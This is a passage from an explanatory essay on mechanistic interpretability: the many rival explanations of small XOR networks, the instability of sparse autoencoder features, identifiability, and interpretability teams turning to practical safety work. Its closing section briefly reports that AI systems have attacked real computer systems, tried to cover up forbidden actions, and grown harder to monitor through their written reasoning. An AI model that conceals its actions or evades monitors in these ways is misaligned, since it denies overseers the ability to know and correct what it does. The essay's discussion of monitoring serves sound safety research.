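The integral is a better account because it explains the weights. The description in terms of products gave the right result for every input, but it had to be checked input by input, like the table of twenty pictures. The squares supplied a possible mechanism, but these networks use a different one. The integral implies that a neuron reading at angle φ should write at angle 2φ, which we can check in the weights without running the network. It also implies, as exact multiplication does not, that the signal should fade as the two angles approach opposite sides of the circle, where A is zero.

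All three accounts have the same input and output variables for the layer. An interchange intervention that replaced one number's angle with another's would give the same answer under each account, so even a perfect score on that test could not have shown which was right about the step in between.

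## Whether a network has one correct set of variables

Researchers could choose between the three accounts of modular addition because only one explained the weights. This might suggest that every network has one correct set of variables, which enough work would reveal. We can check this for a very small network by listing the possible explanations and counting how many pass the usual tests.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

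In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it twice, once starting from circuits and once from algorithms.

For the circuit search, they took every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) or OR (1 if at least one is). A reading counted if some cut-off on the neuron's activation gave the gate's value every time. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 did not count as a new reading. The circuits had 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

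For the algorithm search, they wrote down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and tried to match the intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They tested each match with interchange interventions and kept those with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. After they removed matches that another perfect match already covered, 159 remained, including matches for both algorithms. Finding these matches did not require the flexible maps that can align a network with any algorithm.

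A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have so many readings. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a circuit with two neurons in each hidden layer. One neuron in its second hidden layer has three levels of activation, and the cut-off can go between any two of them:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at 0.777 | Cut-off at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
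| Different | High | 1 | 1 |

The neuron's variable is "the inputs are not both 1" with the lower cut-off and "the inputs differ" with the higher one. In the second case the neuron already holds the answer, so the output can be described as a copy of it. The output can also be described as the reverse of the neighbouring neuron alone, since that neuron also separates matching inputs from different ones.

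Some of the 24 readings are nearly the same. Two of them assign the same gate to every other neuron, and in both the output ignores this one. They differ only in what this neuron would compute for a combination of first-layer values that never occurs. But the reading in which the output copies the neuron differs substantially from the one in which the output ignores it, because they predict different results if someone overrides the neuron. The circuit search kept both because it checked readings only against activations that the inputs produce.

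Interventions do narrow the choice of algorithm, but they can leave more than one. For this second network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and found a perfect alignment for only four.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

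Training one network on several logic gates at once instead reduced the number of explanations per gate. That number fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change up to six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network trained on more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently.

A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more to do, so it's hard to say which trend would be stronger. XOR is especially easy to explain in many different ways, because an explanation has to fit only four inputs and there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs to test. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. But they had made those layers only three neurons wide so that they could list the circuits, so this is weak evidence about large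 networks.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that always choosing the smallest circuit would restore uniqueness. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra node seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They have more hope for stricter tests, which would require an explanation to cover every state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Such tests would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, because the researchers tested each one only with everything else deleted. The six-component circuit for "her" also passed that kind of test, but it failed when some of the other components were restored.

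### Sparse autoencoders from different starting points

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can repeat a method and check whether they get the same result. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn substantially different latents if they start from different random weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured whether each latent reappears in other SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They trained every SAE on the same activations in the same order and varied only the starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

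On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training helped only up to a point, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An SAE that instead used the ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

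Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents were also active less often, and their descriptions were more likely to be about word fragments.

The threshold of 0.7 is lenient enough to match different features. In the egg-and-cube layer, the dictionary vectors for "red" and "red cube" have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, so an SAE that had learned colours and shapes would count as agreeing perfectly with one that had learned types of object. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell for every type of SAE.

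As a group, the unstable latents spanned a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones did, and the main directions of that part were similar from run to run. The SAEs seemed to cover the same subspace but divide it up differently. The egg-and-cube layer is a simple example, since its dictionary of properties and its dictionary of objects describe the same plane.

To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrelated, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated directions in almost every run, but a typical direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A crowded subspace is therefore enough to make latents unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent in GPT-2. The subspace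 in GPT-2 was also much less compact than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space.

Agreement between runs is still useful evidence. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer stable latents, although automatic descriptions of their latents could still score well. But SAEs can agree because they share a bias. If sparsity favours types of object over colours and shapes, every run may learn types of object, whatever variables the network uses. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling latents from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. These dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, but pooling can't remove an error that all the runs make.

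### Assumptions that would make the answer unique

Statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades. Researchers in causal representation learning assume that some true variables, such as an object's colour and shape, produced the data through an unknown function, and they study when those variables can be recovered. A method succeeds if it finds the variables up to order and scale, so colour can come first or second, and red can be +1 or +5.

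Data alone are not enough to identify the correct hidden variables. Suppose two hidden variables are independent and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two new variables that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Both pairs fit the data equally well, so we cannot identify the original pair, however much data we have. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that recovering hidden variables without labels is impossible in general unless we make further assumptions.

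Extra information about changes can break the tie. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of examples that differ in a few unknown concepts. Suppose we apply the idea to pairs of pictures in the egg-and-cube layer and look for coordinates in which each pair differs as little as possible:

| Pairs of pictures | Differences in activation | Coordinates found |
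|---|---|---|
| Differ in colour or shape, but not both | Along (1, 0) or (0, 1) | h₁ and h₂ |
| Always differ in both | Along (1, 1) or (1, −1) | u and v |

Both rows use the same network and method. With the first set of pairs we recover colour and shape, up to order and scale, and with the second we recover the mixed coordinates. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about text, where the method will not find sentiment and topic separately if the two always change together in the training pairs.

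This is a serious problem for language models, because ordinary text rarely changes one concept at a time. Researchers can write better pairs, but then they have to know which concepts to vary. A fixed list of variables also may not have produced the text. Even if it did, finding those variables in a model's activations wouldn't show that the model computes with them. The guarantee therefore holds only under conditions that Méloux and colleagues suspect may be too strong to be realistic.

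### The hope for a complete list of features

Some researchers have hoped that networks have a definite list of units. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes this view as a combination of two claims. The first, the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that all or nearly all of the features a network uses have their own directions. The second, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together they imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

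Evidence supports the view that a network has one correct set of variables. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave theoretical reasons to expect features to have their own directions, and researchers then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find many convincing examples. The view would also be very useful if true, because one could make a network safe by listing all its features and checking whether any is dangerous.

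Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the post, accepts that many features have directions but doubts that they all do. He also doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. For example, "dog" could be one concept or a combination of "greyhound", "poodle" and the other breeds. A large enough dictionary could have an entry for each breed, or even for each text in the training data. Smith compares such a dictionary to the work of a Borges character with a perfect memory, who gives every number its own name, such as "Olimar" or "the Whale", which is precise but defeats the purpose of a number system.

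Another objection is that some variables have no meaning outside the computation. Many programs count how often they have repeated a step, and the counter may not correspond to anything in the input or the output. If a network had such a variable, nobody could label it just by reading the texts that activate it, because they would first have to understand the algorithm. A variable's meaning may also change with context. Smith found latents in small Pythia models that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but seemed to stand for something more specific in the texts that activated them most.

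His deepest objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the results were better on average. It must record the decision somewhere, but it may not record the reason, so even a complete catalogue of its features could leave the reason out.

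This example shows that such knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show that language models have much of it. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Defenders of the catalogue can also drop the requirement that people understand every feature. A commenter on the post noted that current methods may be unable to tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or the features are just hard for people to understand.

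Smith replied that the strong hypothesis should imply, for example, that SAEs settle on the same features if they are large enough or tuned well enough. In 2024 he knew of no evidence that they did. The evidence since then is mixed. Leask and colleagues found that the latents of smaller dictionaries keep splitting and recombining in larger ones, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half the latents in one setting reappear almost every time. I think that is too much agreement for the latents to be arbitrary, but not enough for them to be a complete list of the network's features.

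The objections matter most when a researcher wants to guarantee that a network represents nothing worrying, because that requires a complete list of its features. Showing that it does represent something worrying takes only one good example. In a later comment on his post, Smith judged that his argument had been correct and had anticipated a shift away from the strong feature hypothesis.

Cammarata (2026) has since revived a version of this hope, with neurons in place of latents. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks. When he and others first studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.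 He concludes that the old network's confusing neurons came from faults in its design, not from superposition, and he extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis.

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, gives further reasons in a companion post. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the forum user testingthewaters, one of them is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain feed-forward layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. The summary also notes that one purpose of interpretability was to predict behaviour in situations unlike the training data, which is a harder test than describing how neurons behave on familiar text.

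If Cammarata is right, researchers no longer have to choose between neurons and other directions, but they would still have to decide which variable each neuron represents. The circuit search on the XOR network looked only at single neurons and still found hundreds of interpretations per circuit.

### Explanations already in the network

One can believe that a network has a correct explanation without believing in a catalogue of features. Networks often work on inputs they have never seen, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such a network must have picked up some regularity in its training data. A regularity lets us describe many cases briefly, as one equation and a starting position describe every later position of a pendulum. On their view, the network's internal steps must use the regularity, so they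 already amount to an explanation of its behaviour, and the researcher's task is to extract it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this the ur-explanation and hold that it is unique. On their view, a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, in addition to its results matching the network's outputs. This gives a good reason to reject the table of twenty pictures, which describes each case separately and so captures no regularity.

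The readings of the XOR circuit are harder to choose between this way, because each one matches the activations at every neuron, once we have chosen the cut-offs, and gives the right output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the shortest reading is the best, but they accept that a shorter explanation doesn't always help us understand more, since a compressed file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

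They also move closer to their opponents by conceding that an explanation depends on the researcher's starting concepts and assumptions, and on the researcher's goals. Anyone who uses an SAE, for instance, assumes that features are sparse and linear. A rough account may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee its safety. The meaning of "precise" also depends on a choice of measure. So even if there is only one thing to explain, it may have several good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people may be able to understand what networks learn, but nobody has shown this. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it's true.

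### Variables relative to interactions and purposes

Joshi and colleagues ask which variables we could discover with the interactions available to us, rather than which variables are real. They compare this to meeting speakers of an unknown language. If someone says a word that seems to mean "cold", it could refer to the temperature, to discomfort or to an unfriendly person. More conversations will rule out some of these meanings, but at any point we know only which meanings fit the conversations so far.

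In the egg-and-cube layer, for example, "object type" and "colour and shape" both fitted the results until we could replace h₂ alone. A claim about variables should therefore come with a list of the inputs and interventions used to test it.

A realist can agree with all of this, because it is about what we can find out, not what exists. A harder problem is that some of the available interventions are misleading, like the single-coordinate swaps that seemed to reveal a carry digit in Llama. Someone still has to decide which interactions count, and a list of the possible ones doesn't help with that.

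Another view is that the right variables depend on what the description is for. The table is enough to check a network on twenty fixed pictures. The four object types are convenient for testing how it treats each kind of familiar object. We need colour and shape to predict what happens when someone edits the shape and leaves the colour alone. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which of the three descriptions is the network's own.

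Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also think this view settles the dispute about dormant pathways. In that dispute, Wu and colleagues wanted explanations that predict and control a network's behaviour, while Makelov and colleagues wanted explanations that describe its normal mechanism.

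The comparison with physics is not quite fair to the realist, because the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while the rival readings of the XOR circuit disagree about some interventions. Once we have chosen a purpose, the network still determines whether a description serves it, so the purpose alone doesn't make the description correct. A demanding purpose can rule out almost every description. For example, an alignment that only controls a model's answers in familiar situations isn't enough if we want to know what the model will do in unfamiliar ones.

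### The unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues extend their advice about single neurons to every kind of unit, recommending that researchers treat it as a hypothesis and revisit it as results come in. One test is to look at neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after excluding every neuron that was individually selective. A study of selective neurons alone would have missed this information. Conversely, someone who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough.

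Interventions can also show that a chosen unit is too small. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex become active. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so an account of only one half would be incomplete.

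Hu and colleagues then suggest looking for what stays the same when other things change. Some circuits keep roughly the same algorithm during training and across model sizes, even when different attention heads carry it out. In such cases the algorithm may be a better unit than the heads. They likewise read the results of Gerasimov and colleagues as a reason to prefer the subspace to the latents within it.

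Stability is a sensible criterion, but it can't be the only one. The most stable description of an XOR network is that it computes XOR, which doesn't explain how the network does it. A good unit has to be stable and also detailed enough to predict the results of interventions inside the network.

### The turn to practical work

While this debate continued, two of the largest interpretability teams stopped treating a complete account of a network as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The DeepMind team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures progress by experiment.

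Anthropic's team also changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

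Monitoring and investigation need different things from a variable. A monitor can use any quantity that reliably predicts bad behaviour, even if many others would work equally well. Joshi and colleagues accept the value of such work but warn that a useful predictor may fail when conditions change, and argue that causal methods can help specify when it should keep working. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. An investigator has to show that the model used a quantity, and in what role, because a quantity can accompany a decision without influencing it.
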